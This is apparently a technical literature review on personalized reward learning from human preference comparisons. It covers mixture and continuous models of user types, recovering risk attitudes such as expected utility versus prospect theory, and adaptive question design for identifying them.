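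The learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true ones, compared with 0.54 for a method that ignored both risk attitudes and reasoning levels. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modeling each one. The task was easier than learning rewards from real users. Tian and colleagues fixed the choice sensitivity at its true value, did not estimate the curvature of the value function, and allowed only positive rewards, so loss aversion had no effect. Both people followed prospect theory, and only their reasoning levels were uncertain.

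Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the value function of prospect theory from behavior but take the rewards as known, so they don't have to separate what people want from how they treat risk. In a grid world, they also fitted the wrong kind of value function to 10,000 simulated paths. The average error in the predicted action probabilities rose from 0.015 to 0.054, yet the fitted model still predicted the most likely path correctly. A developer who checks only whether a learner predicts the most common action could therefore miss that it uses the wrong kind of value function.

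Ratliff and Mazumdar also solve a problem with training such a model by gradient descent. When the exponent is below one, the value function is infinitely steep at the reference point, which makes training slow and unstable. They replace x^a with (x + ε)^a − ε^a for a small ε, which keeps the slope finite and hardly changes the function elsewhere. In their experiments, this made learning markedly faster.

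Other systems choose one rule for all users. *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation* (2020) uses prospect theory with personal risk preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) assumes expected utility and leaves prospect theory to future work. Tung and colleagues use both rules, but fit a separate learner for each.

A small search of machine-learning preprints found no learner that infers whether each user follows expected utility or prospect theory. The search did not cover adaptive experiments or inverse reinforcement learning with coherent risk measures (a family of rules from finance), so such a learner may exist in either area.

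## Fitting mixtures of rewards to many people

Few learners infer a person's decision rule, but many in machine learning infer which reward function a person has. Nearly all of these use the same Bradley-Terry formula for everyone to convert rewards into choice probabilities. They are still useful examples for inferring risk types, because they also have to identify a person's type from a handful of choices.

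### How one reward model misrepresents a mixed population

Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers by one unit of reward, and the other 30% prefer long answers by ten units. On average, long answers are better by 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 units. But the 70% pick the short answer 73% of the time and the 30% almost never do, so short answers win 51% of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to this data therefore gives short answers the higher reward. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the model can make this mistake however strong the minority's preference is.

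They also work out what the standard fit does when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the differences in features between options follow a normal distribution. Up to a positive multiple, the fit recovers

E[ω(θ) · θ], where ω(θ) = the average of P · (1 − P) over all pairs

Here θ contains one person's reward weights, and P is the probability that this person picks the first option of a pair. The product P · (1 − P) is 0.25 for an indifferent person and 0.0475 for someone who picks a favorite 95% of the time. The indifferent person therefore has about five times as much influence on the result.

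This calculation assumes that everyone has the same choice sensitivity. If sensitivity varies between people, the most consistent annotators may not be the ones with the most to lose.

Aouad and colleagues' remedy, the sign estimator, picks the reward function that correctly predicts the winner of the most comparisons, regardless of the margin. If people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, a majority prefers one option to another exactly when its average utility is higher, so the estimator ranks the options correctly given enough data. Tastes in the 70–30 example are not symmetric, and the sign estimator would also rank short answers higher there.

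Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people based on long interviews with real ones. A language model estimated each simulated person's preferences over 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The standard fit produced reward weights that pointed 63° away from the population's true average, and the sign estimator reduced the angle to 41°. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from about 12% to 8%. The 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports that the estimator made better predictions on real human feedback than the standard method and several methods that model groups of users. However, the estimator produces only one reward function for everybody.

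A single reward function can serve a minority very badly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two conflicting sets of tastes and fitted one reward model to all of them. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices and only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than chance.

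### The error that remains

A more flexible reward function does not solve this problem. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a lower bound on the prediction error of any single Bradley-Terry model when the population consists of K groups:

loss ≥ 2ρK · Var(p₁, …, p_K) + H

The loss is the average negative log of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. ρ is a lower bound on every group's share for every prompt, and p_k is the average probability that group k prefers the first answer. The variance weights the groups equally, and the bound averages it over prompts. H is an entropy term that does not depend on the reward function.

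Suppose one of two equal groups picks answer A 90% of the time and the other picks it 10% of the time. The best single model predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.69. A learner given each person's group would have a loss of 0.33. The gap is 0.37, slightly more than the variance term's lower bound of 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.16 = 0.32.

Without information about the person, a mixture model also predicts 50%, so it has no advantage over the single model. It needs evidence of the person's group, either from that person's other choices or from the prompt. The bound depends only on how often each group picks each answer, so the same gap would appear if the groups had identical rewards but treated probabilities differently, as long as the options had uncertain outcomes.

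### Sorting each person into one group

The simplest mixture gives every person exactly one group. Chakraborty and colleagues start with K reward models and repeat two steps:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices together.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it.

This method, called hard clustering, is a version of the EM algorithm that assigns each user to one group instead of using posterior probabilities. In the experiment, 60 simulated users were split equally between two groups with different tastes. The researchers repeated it with three pairs of groups, and each time the algorithm had sorted all the users correctly after the fourth round. The test was easy because the simulated users in a group shared the same instructions and the algorithm was given the number of groups. The researchers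 then trained a single language model to serve the worse-off group as well as possible.

Here, a type is a person's reward model. A new user has to supply enough comparisons for the learner to choose between the models, and the number needed depends on how often the models predict different choices.

Hard clustering has two weaknesses that matter for risk types. First, the assignment step ignores the size of each group, so it would assign the earlier person with three choices to expected utility, although the posterior probability of that type was only 0.30.

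The second weakness of hard clustering is that assigning each person to just one group exaggerates the differences between groups. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Cleo took a ticket nine, seven and four times out of ten. Hard clustering would put Ben in Ana's group, with a rate of 80%, and leave Cleo alone in a group with a rate of 40%. One round of ordinary EM gave 81% and 49%, because Ben counted partly toward each group.

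More groups can also make the results worse. Aouad and colleagues tried the same hard-clustering algorithm on simulated people who each made five comparisons. Using two groups brought the estimate closer to the population's average than a single model did, but with three or five groups the estimate got worse again. They suggest that the groups had become too small or that the algorithm had stopped at a poor solution. The sign estimator beat all these versions without using data on who made which choice.

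#### Clusters of real annotators

Evidence from real annotators is weaker. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used comparisons of Reddit summaries labeled with annotator IDs. They trained a language model to learn a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 annotators, used these lists to divide the annotators into two groups, and fitted a separate reward model to each. The group models picked the preferred summary in 53.2% and 52.7% of test comparisons, compared with 52.1% for a single model.

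All three models are barely better than guessing, and the gain is about one percentage point or less. The lists don't show much of a pattern either. The strongest similarity the study highlights between two annotators is a cosine of 0.45, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. If 21 lists of this length pointed in random directions, about seven of the 210 pairs would be at least that similar, so the two groups could easily be an accident of the training run.

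Hard clustering would need only a small change to include decision rules. Each cluster would have its own rule V as well as its own reward, and the learner would use both to calculate the probability of a person's choices. The calculation would also require each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities, which comparisons of finished summaries don't provide.

### Soft mixtures

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, keep the posterior probabilities. Their method, EM-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO can skip that step because the language model implies a reward of its own. If q₀ is the language model before this training and q_k is the one for class k, the implied reward of answer y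 to prompt x is

r_k(x, y) = log [ q_k(y | x) / q₀(y | x) ]

up to a scaling factor. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely. With two answers, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between their implied rewards into P_k, the probability that a member of class k makes a given choice.

The algorithm starts with K copies of the language model and equal class shares. It sets the first assignments with K-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points, and then alternates the same two steps that economists use to fit risk types. The E step computes each person's posterior type probabilities τ(i,k), with P_k as the probability of each choice. The M step updates the shares and, instead of estimating a few risk parameters, trains the language models:

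new q_k = the language model that maximizes Σ over i of τ(i,k) · Σ over j of log P_k(choice j of i)

Here j runs over all of person i's choices. If the K models share no parameters, the M step splits into K separate DPO runs, where run k weights each of person i's comparisons by τ(i,k).

#### Polling data from four countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They simulated 1,500 people for training, split 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% among the countries, and each person answered 32 questions. They drew each answer at random according to the national results. For example, a simulated Mexican supported using the army against drug traffickers with 84% probability, opposed it with 13% probability and otherwise gave no opinion. For each answer, they picked another option at random as the rejected one, which gave 48,000 comparisons.

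The researchers did not give the algorithm anyone's country. For each country, they reported the result of the trained model that suited it best. The table averages these results over the four countries.

| Method | Reward margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 1.03 | 73.0% |
| K-means groups, one model each | 1.11 | 73.3% |
| EM-DPO | 1.38 | 73.5% |
| One model per country, using the true labels | 1.11 | 74.0% |

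The reward margin is the average difference in implied reward between the chosen answer and the rejected one. EM-DPO's margin was a third higher than the single model's, but its accuracy was only half a percentage point higher. In Indonesia and Mexico, the single model was slightly more accurate than EM-DPO.

The researchers suggest that EM-DPO achieved larger margins than the models with true labels because it found structure within the countries. But a larger margin may only mean that the model is more confident, since doubling every implied reward doubles every margin without changing the order of any pair. Accuracy is a better measure of whether the classes help, although it had little room to improve here because answers drawn at random cannot be predicted reliably.

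Each type in EM-DPO is a language model, and each person has some probability of belonging to each type. The experiment used 32 answers per person. The paper also proves that one two-way comparison per person isn't enough to identify the distribution of tastes, however many people there are.

Decision rules would fit easily into the E step but not into the M step. Suppose users compare two medical recommendations, each of which could turn out well or badly. DPO gives each recommendation a single implied reward, which would combine how much the user minds a bad outcome with how the user treats its probability. To separate the two, a developer would have to return to an explicit reward model that scores the outcomes, apply a different V in each class, and then train the language model.

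### Mixtures that depend on the prompt

The same person may want jokes in a birthday message and accuracy in a tax question. Shen and colleagues therefore let the mixture weights depend on the prompt x:

P(A over B | x) = f₁(x) · P₁(A over B | x) + … + f_K(x) · P_K(A over B | x)

Each P_k is a Bradley-Terry probability based on its own reward function, and a small neural network called a router calculates the weights f_k(x). A penalty keeps the router from relying on one reward function for everything. The training data are ordinary comparisons, without labels explaining why someone preferred an answer.

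In the second stage, the router learns to respond to context, such as a statement that the user wants a funny answer. For each training example, the learner first calculates how well each reward function predicted the choice and updates the weights:

new weight of k = old weight of k · P_k^(1/T) / Σ over m of (old weight of m · P_m^(1/T))

The router then learns to reproduce the new weights from the prompt and the context. The update comes from the Hedge algorithm, an online learning method, and with T = 1 it is Bayes' rule. If two reward functions start with equal weights and assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to the actual choice, their new weights are 0.67 and 0.33. Setting T to 0.5 makes the update stronger and gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

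Shen and colleagues tested both stages on two data sets with labels for 14 qualities, including clarity, humor and verbosity. They withheld these labels in the first stage. In the second, they trained the router on 50 examples per quality with a description of what the user wanted.

| Method | HelpSteer2 (5 qualities) | RPR (9 qualities) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
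| Mixture with the trained router | 78.3% | 82.2% |

The large gain on RPR came mostly from having several reward functions, since the mixture with fixed weights achieved about three quarters of it. The gain also depended on the training data. With reward functions trained on a much larger general data set, the router's accuracy on RPR was only 1.1 points higher than the single reward function's (81.1% versus 80.0%).

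This model assigns types to comparisons rather than to people. A new user supplies only a description of what they want, without any comparisons. The "users" in these tests were qualities such as humor, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real users often don't state their intentions.

Prompt-dependent weights could help model risk types if people change rules from task to task, as Harrison and Rutström suspected. The router might give more weight to prospect theory for a question about insurance, and more to expected utility for a question about a retirement fund. But this would again be a mixture over choices, which would not learn about a person unless the developer also gave the router that person's answers as context. A learner could instead use the prompt to set the prior and the person's previous choices to update it.

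### A continuous vector for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do without a fixed list of classes. They describe each user by a vector z, a list of numbers that can take any value, and train two networks together. The first, the encoder, takes a few of the user's comparisons and returns a bell-shaped distribution over z. The second takes an outcome and a value of z and returns a reward. Training maximizes

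E[ log P(choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a standard distribution that is the same for everyone. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalizes the encoder for moving far from p, which makes it less likely to give every user an arbitrary code that works only for the comparisons it has seen.

One experiment simulated two users, one who rated chatbot answers by helpfulness and one who rated them by honesty, and excluded the pairs of answers on which they agreed. An ordinary reward model based on GPT-2 was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing, because the two users' preferences canceled out. The model with a vector for each user was right 74.8% of the time. With four simulated users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. A new user had to answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey.

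When the researchers plotted the values of z, the two simulated users formed separate clusters, even though z is continuous. A continuous model can therefore find groups if they exist, but it doesn't return a class share or a posterior probability for each group. A developer would need these to say how likely a user is to follow prospect theory.

Poddar and colleagues write that they are concerned less with irrational choices than with rational people who want different things, and that their method could easily accommodate choice models other than Bradley-Terry. The scale of the rewards would need care, though, because comparisons do not fix it, and the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z. In some of their robot experiments, they addressed this by replacing each state's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to the others.

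The replacement keeps the order of the states but changes the gaps between them, and a rule for risky choices depends on those gaps. Suppose three states have rewards of 0, 1 and 5. An expected-utility user values a gamble with a 25% chance of the best state and a 75% chance of the worst at 1.25, so they prefer it to the middle state. After the replacement, the gamble is worth 0.40 and the middle state 0.42, so the preference reverses. For risk types, giving two reference outcomes the same rewards for every user would be a safer way to fix the scale, though it would also require estimating each user's choice sensitivity.

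A developer would also want to split z into one part for the rewards and another for the treatment of risk. A single network given z and the whole gamble might predict choices well, but it would not show whether the rewards or the treatment of risk explained them.

### Weighted combinations of shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler continuous model. The learner fits a small number B of basis reward functions to everyone's comparisons, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

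r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · R₁(x, y) + … + w_iB · R_B(x, y)

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. One basis function might reward short answers and another detailed ones, although the learner finds the functions itself and nobody names them. For a new user, the learner keeps the basis functions fixed and estimates only the B weights, so a few comparisons can be enough.

Because the weights must add up to 1, the learner cannot model a user's random answers with a reward function whose values are all small. It can only fit such answers by mixing basis functions that cancel each other out, so a careless user may look like someone with mixed tastes.

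Bose and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. PersonalLLM has simulated users, and in its most diverse version each user's preferences closely follow one of ten existing reward models. The second data set contains the Reddit summaries, with 40 real annotators. The third, PRISM, comes from conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The method beat all its competitors on all three, and for new users in PRISM it beat a single reward model by ten points.

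That lead disappeared when Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran the same methods alongside their own in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows the accuracy for new users in both studies, using the most diverse version of PersonalLLM and the larger training set of Reddit summaries.

| Data | Comparisons per new user (2025) | One model (2025) | LoRe (2025) | One model (2026) | LoRe (2026) | New method (2026) |
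|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

In the rerun, a single model for everyone also beat the continuous vectors of Poddar and colleagues on all three data sets. Bose and colleagues trained a simple layer on top of a strong existing reward model, which they left unchanged, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a much smaller language model. Both studies may therefore be right about their own settings, but a developer should not assume that a personalized model will beat a well-trained single one. On the data from real people, even the best method in the rerun gained only one or two percentage points.

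#### Adding uncertainty about the weights

Lee and colleagues criticize LoRe for returning one set of weights for each user, whether the user has made three choices or thirty. Their method represents users and basis functions as bell curves in a common space. Each comparison from a user produces one bell curve, and the method multiplies these together, so that precise observations count for more and the result narrows as data accumulate. The closer a user's curve is to a basis function's curve, the larger the user's weight on that function.

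The method also makes more cautious predictions when the basis functions disagree. If μ and σ² are the weighted mean and variance of the basis functions' reward differences between two answers, the predicted probability is approximately

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)))

where π is the number 3.14. Suppose one basis function favors A by 2 units and another favors B by 1. For a user with equal weights on both, μ is 0.5 and σ² is 2.25, so the probability is 0.59 instead of the 0.62 that the ordinary formula would give. For a user with all the weight on the first function, σ² is zero and the probability is 0.88 under both formulas.

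Lee and colleagues tested the method on PRISM with one to nine comparisons from each new user. Its lead over the best competitor was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, when the user had supplied only one comparison. Once the language model has processed the comparisons, the method estimates a new user's weights in less than a millisecond, while the methods that refit the weights for each user, including LoRe, take around 100 milliseconds.

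#### Decision rules and shared rewards

Expected utility works well with shared basis rewards because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. A developer could calculate the expected value of each basis function for every option, then estimate a new user's weights as before. Prospect theory doesn't allow this shortcut, because its value function is nonlinear in the total reward and its decision weights depend on how the person ranks the outcomes. The learner has to combine the basis functions into a total reward for each outcome before applying the value function and decision weights.

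If the rules themselves were basis functions, with one function for an option's value under expected utility and another for its value under prospect theory, combining them would describe a third way of treating probabilities rather than uncertainty about whether a person is like Ruth or like Paul. Someone with equal coefficients on both functions would give a 5% chance a weight of about 0.09, halfway between Ruth's 0.05 and Paul's 0.13.

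### Groups or a continuum?

The two kinds of model can give the same first prediction but different second ones. Suppose one reward function scores a short answer three units higher than a long one, and another scores the long answer three units higher. A user who weights both functions equally is indifferent and will pick the short answer half the time, however often we ask. If instead each function describes one of two equally common groups, a user from an unknown group also has a 50% chance of picking the short answer first. After that choice, though, the chance of a second short answer is 91%, because the first choice strongly indicates which group the user is in.

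Bose and colleagues argue against dividing users into categories because people in the same category can still want different things. They mainly criticize categories that researchers define in advance, such as age groups or personality types, but the objection also applies to groups that an algorithm finds. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* adds that a fixed set of reward models cannot represent a new user who is unlike any existing group, so the developer has to collect more data and retrain.

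The paper's alternative is a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that reads a user's previous choices and predicts the next one without retraining. However, the paper proves that a simplified version with one layer can remain wrong about some new users even after unlimited two-way comparisons. The layer receives the comparisons as an average, which is a curved function of the user's reward weights, but it can only apply a linear correction. Adding response times removes the error because they indicate how strong each preference is. The error comes from the simplified network, and a learner that fits a user's weights by maximum likelihood doesn't have it if the user answers enough varied questions.

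Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum. But they note that psychologists, economists and designers of recommender systems routinely use discrete types as an approximation, and argue that types are easier to interpret and easier to identify from limited data. Whether types are easier to identify depends on how many there are, as Aouad and colleagues' results with three and five groups show. Ease of interpretation is a more secure advantage, because a developer can read the answers that one of four language models produces and describe its character, which is harder to do with a point in a high-dimensional space.

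The experiments don't settle the dispute because neither Bose and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested a finite mixture against their methods, even though the most diverse users in PersonalLLM nearly fall into ten separate types. The table compares what each design would need to infer risk types.

| Design | What a type is | Belongs to | A new user supplies | Change needed for decision rules |
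|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clusters (Chakraborty and colleagues) | A reward model | A person | Enough comparisons to choose a model | A separate V for each cluster |
| Soft mixture (Chidambaram and colleagues) | A language model | A person, with a probability | 32 comparisons in the experiment | An explicit reward for each outcome |
| Prompt-dependent mixture (Shen and colleagues) | A reward function | A prompt | A description of what they want | Weights that also use the person's past choices |
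| Continuous vector (Poddar and colleagues) | A point in a space | A person | 2–8 comparisons | Separate parts for reward and risk |
| Shared rewards (Bose and colleagues) | A set of weights | A person | About 4, 9 or 50 comparisons | V applied after combining the rewards |
| Shared rewards with uncertainty (Lee and colleagues) | A distribution that determines the weights | A person | 1–9 comparisons | V applied after combining the rewards |

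A learner can treat rewards as varying continuously across people while sorting people into groups by how they handle risk. Tastes in chatbot answers probably vary continuously, so personal weights on shared rewards can represent them. The evidence for groups is better for decision rules, since Bruhin and colleagues could place nearly every participant in Zurich and Beijing firmly in one class. A developer could therefore give each user personal weights on shared rewards and a posterior probability for each of two rules. For a new user, the learner would fit the weights once under each rule and compare how well the two versions explain the user's choices. This comparison should average over the plausible weights instead of using only the best ones, because otherwise a rule with more freedom to fit a few choices would look better than it is.

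None of the language-model data in these studies could train such a learner, because the annotators and simulated users compared finished answers. The learner can distinguish the rules only if its queries include options with more than one possible outcome.

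## Choosing questions that reveal a person's risk type

Ordinary annotation does not include such options. Comparing two finished chatbot answers involves no probabilities, so the learner cannot infer anything about g from these comparisons, however many it collects.

An annotator who reads a confident answer about a drug dose might reject it because they see a 10% chance that it is wrong. The preference data doesn't include that estimate, so the learner can't distinguish an annotator who thought an error likely from one who overweighted a small chance of error or one who dreaded the consequences. The developer therefore has to state the outcomes and their probabilities in the question. For example, a user could choose between a tool that always gives a short correct answer and one that gives a thorough answer 80% of the time and no answer otherwise.

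### Questions that separate the two rules

At a 1% risk of collision, Ann and Ben accepted the same delay. The learner can distinguish them with a second question about a 50% risk. Ann's acceptable delay grows 50-fold, in proportion to the risk, while Ben's grows only about 11-fold, because w(0.5) is about 11 times w(0.01). This comparison doesn't require an estimate of how much either of them minds a collision, because that quantity cancels out when each person's second delay is divided by their first.

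This test assumes that every minute of delay is equally bad. If Ann minded the second minute more than the first, her acceptable delay would also grow less than 50-fold, and she would look a little like Ben.

Common-ratio pairs avoid that problem. The learner offers a choice between two gambles, then offers the pair again with both winning probabilities divided by the same number. Here the first choice is between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and the second is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The table shows how three people value the four options.

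| Person | $30 for certain | 80% chance of $40 | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, a = 0.49 (Ruth) | 5.29 | 4.88 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Expected utility, a = 0.88 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 4.99 | 5.14 |
| Prospect theory, a = 0.88, g = 0.61 (Paul) | 19.9 | 15.6 | 5.80 | 6.70 |

Ruth prefers the $30 prize in both pairs, and the second person prefers the $40 prize in both. Under expected utility, dividing the probabilities by four divides both values by four, so the preference can't change. But Paul switches from the sure $30 to the chance of $40. This switch is called the common-ratio effect. Prelec recalls in *The Probability Weighting Function* that Kahneman and Tversky explained it by replacing probabilities with nonlinear decision weights.

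No utility function can produce the switch, so the learner doesn't need estimates of what the prizes are worth. This makes the pairs especially useful for a reward model. A short answer and a thorough answer could replace the $30 and the $40, with getting no answer as the outcome worth zero.

However, noise can also produce the switch. If Ruth has a choice sensitivity of 3 and Paul has one of 0.3, each takes the sure $30 a little under 80% of the time. In the second pair, the gap between Ruth's options is only a quarter as large, so she picks the $30 prize just 58% of the time. As a result, she makes the switch that prospect theory predicts 33% of the time and the opposite switch 13% of the time. Paul makes the predicted switch 45% of the time, so observing it once multiplies the odds in favor of prospect theory by only about 1.4.

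The learner gets clearer evidence by asking how large the bigger prize would have to be for the person to find the two options equally good. Under expected utility, this amount is the same in both pairs whatever the utility function, and Ruth would name $47 each time. Paul would want $53 when the alternative is certain but only $34 in the second pair. Errors that are as likely to be too high as too low don't create a difference between the average amounts.

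#### Matched gains and losses

None of these questions shows whether people treat losses specially. For that, the learner can describe the same final amounts once as gains and once as losses:

- You can have $50 for certain or an even chance of $100 or nothing.
- You receive $100. You must then either give back $50 or take an even chance of giving back all $100 or nothing.

Anyone who considers only the final amounts makes the same choice both times. A person with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters takes the sure $50 in the first case, because it is worth 31.3 to them and the gamble 24.2. In the second case they gamble, because the sure loss is worth −70.4 and the gamble −58.8. But the test works only if people feel the $100 is already theirs, which is doubtful when an experimenter has just handed it to them.

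To measure loss aversion (λ), the learner also needs a gamble that mixes a gain with a loss, such as a coin flip that could lose the person $50. Someone who cares only about the average payout accepts the flip if the possible win is more than $50. A rank-dependent user with g = 0.61 and linear utility requires a possible win of at least $69, and a prospect-theory user with the median parameters requires at least $137. A single coin flip can't separate loss aversion from a sharply curved utility function, so the learner should combine it with the other questions.

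### One choice from each person

A developer with millions of users can't always work out their types by asking each of them one question and looking at the totals. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this even for ordinary differences in taste, using a population in which half the people have reward weights θ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, −θ. If someone in the first half picks answer A with probability p, someone in the second half picks it with probability 1 − p. Across the population, A therefore wins half the time whatever the two answers are, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

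Uneven splits cause the same problem. If 60% of people have one taste and 40% have the opposite taste, A wins as often as it would if 20% had the first taste and 80% were indifferent. Collecting one comparison each from more people can't distinguish these two populations, because both produce the same win rate on every pair.

Adding a third option can distinguish users with opposing preferences from indifferent users. For example, users might choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, where each step up in length adds two units of reward for half of them and subtracts two for the other half. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry formula gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Users then choose the short and long answers 44% of the time each and the medium answer 12% of the time, because hardly anyone likes the medium answer best. Indifferent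 users would choose each answer a third of the time. Comparing only two answers can't reveal this difference, because either group would split evenly between them.

Chidambaram and colleagues cite a general theorem that Jeremy Fox and coauthors proved in 2012. One choice per person identifies the whole distribution of tastes, given infinitely many people, if four conditions hold:

- Each choice is among at least three options.
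- The features of the options can vary in every direction around zero.
- The options a person sees are unrelated to that person's tastes.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the distribution's averages, squares and higher moments to determine it, as they do for a normal distribution.

The alternative is to ask each person many two-option questions. If the features vary enough across questions, the person's choice probabilities determine all of their reward weights. But the number of questions has to grow with the number of weights, and a realistic reward model has a great many.

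#### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on 990 phrases, such as "act wild and crazy," each scored on one of five personality traits. They simulated users with three personalities. Two were exact opposites, with 30% of the users each, and the third was unrelated to them. Each user made only one choice, picking the phrase that suited them best from either two or three phrases. The researchers then used EM-DPO to find the groups. The table shows the accuracy of the best resulting language model for each personality.

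| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, using the true labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the two opposite groups, as the theory predicts, and slightly lowered it for the third. Weighted by group size, accuracy rose from 58% to 60%, while the models with true labels reached 74%. Some of this small gain may come from extra data rather than better identification. A user who picks the best of three phrases shows that it beats two others, and so supplies twice as many comparisons as a user who chooses between two. A fairer test would have given the two-option version twice as many users.

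#### What the theorem leaves open for risk types

The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in the weights and that everyone follows the same choice rule. It can cover expected-utility users who choose among gambles, because the expected reward stays linear in the weights when the learner replaces each feature with its average. Prospect theory breaks this linearity, and a population in which some users follow each rule also breaks the second assumption. Barseghyan and Molinari's proof allows two rules, but its outcomes are sums of money that the researcher knows. Neither result shows whether a learner can recover unknown rewards and risk types together.

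Longer menus also have drawbacks, because people overlook options and salience types value an option differently depending on the other options shown. For risk types, several two-option questions per person are probably better. In the example of opposite tastes, a second question is enough to show that there are two groups, because people who picked the long answer once will usually pick it again.

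### Picking each question from the earlier answers

When every user has to answer several questions, the learner can use adaptive design optimization to select each question based on the previous answers. The learner keeps a probability for each theory, calculates what each theory predicts for every candidate question, and asks the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* demonstrated the method in simulations with four theories: expected utility, a weighted variant of it, and the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory. Psychologists also use the method to measure how steeply people discount delayed rewards. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* explains that the method aims to make every question informative.

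For a question with two options, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the type is

information = H(P̄) − Σ over k of τ(k) · H(P_k)

where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1−p) · log₂(1−p)

P_k is the probability that a person of type k picks the first option, τ(k) is the current probability of that type, and P̄ is the average of the P_k, weighted by τ(k). H measures how unpredictable the answer is. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the learner knew the type. If two types are equally likely, a question that identifies the person's type with certainty gives the learner one bit of information.

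The next table applies the formula to Nadia's two questions, with the same choice sensitivity of 0.3 and even odds between the two rules.

| What the learner knows | 5% chance of $200, or $10 | 71% chance of $200, or $100 |
|---|---|---|
| The utility exponent is 0.88 for both rules | 0.23 bits | 0.31 bits |
| The expected-utility exponent could be 0.88 or 0.49 | 0.24 bits | 0.05 bits |

The 71% ticket is the better question if the learner knows the exponent, but it loses most of its value if the person might be like Ruth. The 5% ticket keeps its value because both kinds of expected-utility user take it about a third of the time. A learner that is also estimating rewards should therefore average each P_k over the rewards and parameters that are still plausible. Otherwise it will choose questions that seem to reveal the person's risk type but mostly measure how much they like money.

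Adaptive questions violate one of the theorem's conditions, because the options people see depend on their tastes. But this doesn't bias an individual's posterior, since the learner chooses each question using only the answers it has recorded, and Bayes' rule already accounts for those answers.

### Six theories in 30 questions

*Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (Ray, Golovin and colleagues, 2019) applied adaptive questioning to real people and six theories. *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories* (Ray, 2015) gives the details. The theories were expected value (expected utility with a = 1), expected utility with a curved power function, the original and cumulative versions of prospect theory, and two versions of a theory from finance. According to the finance theory, people like a high average payout, dislike variance and like skewness, which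 is high when a gamble offers a small chance of a large prize.

Each lottery had three outcomes: a loss of $5, $10 or $20; a gain of $5; and a gain of $10, $20 or $50. Varying the amounts and probabilities gave 31,626 possible pairs of lotteries. The program began by giving the six theories equal probability and spreading each theory's probability evenly over a grid of parameter values.

#### Cutting edges

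BROAD uses a different measure than adaptive design optimization to select questions. It draws an edge between every two competing theories and weights it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out either theory, and BROAD selects the question expected to cut the most total weight.

For example, suppose expected value has a probability of 0.5, prospect theory 0.3 and the skewness theory 0.2. The edges then weigh 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, or 0.31 in total. A long shot separates expected value from the other two theories, which both predict that the person will accept it. If the person refuses, the other two theories drop out, which cuts all 0.31. If the person accepts, expected value drops out, which cuts 0.25. The two answers are equally likely, so the question cuts 0.28 on average. A question that separated only prospect theory from the other two would cut 0.24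 on average, and one that separated only the skewness theory would cut 0.19. The program therefore starts with the long shot.

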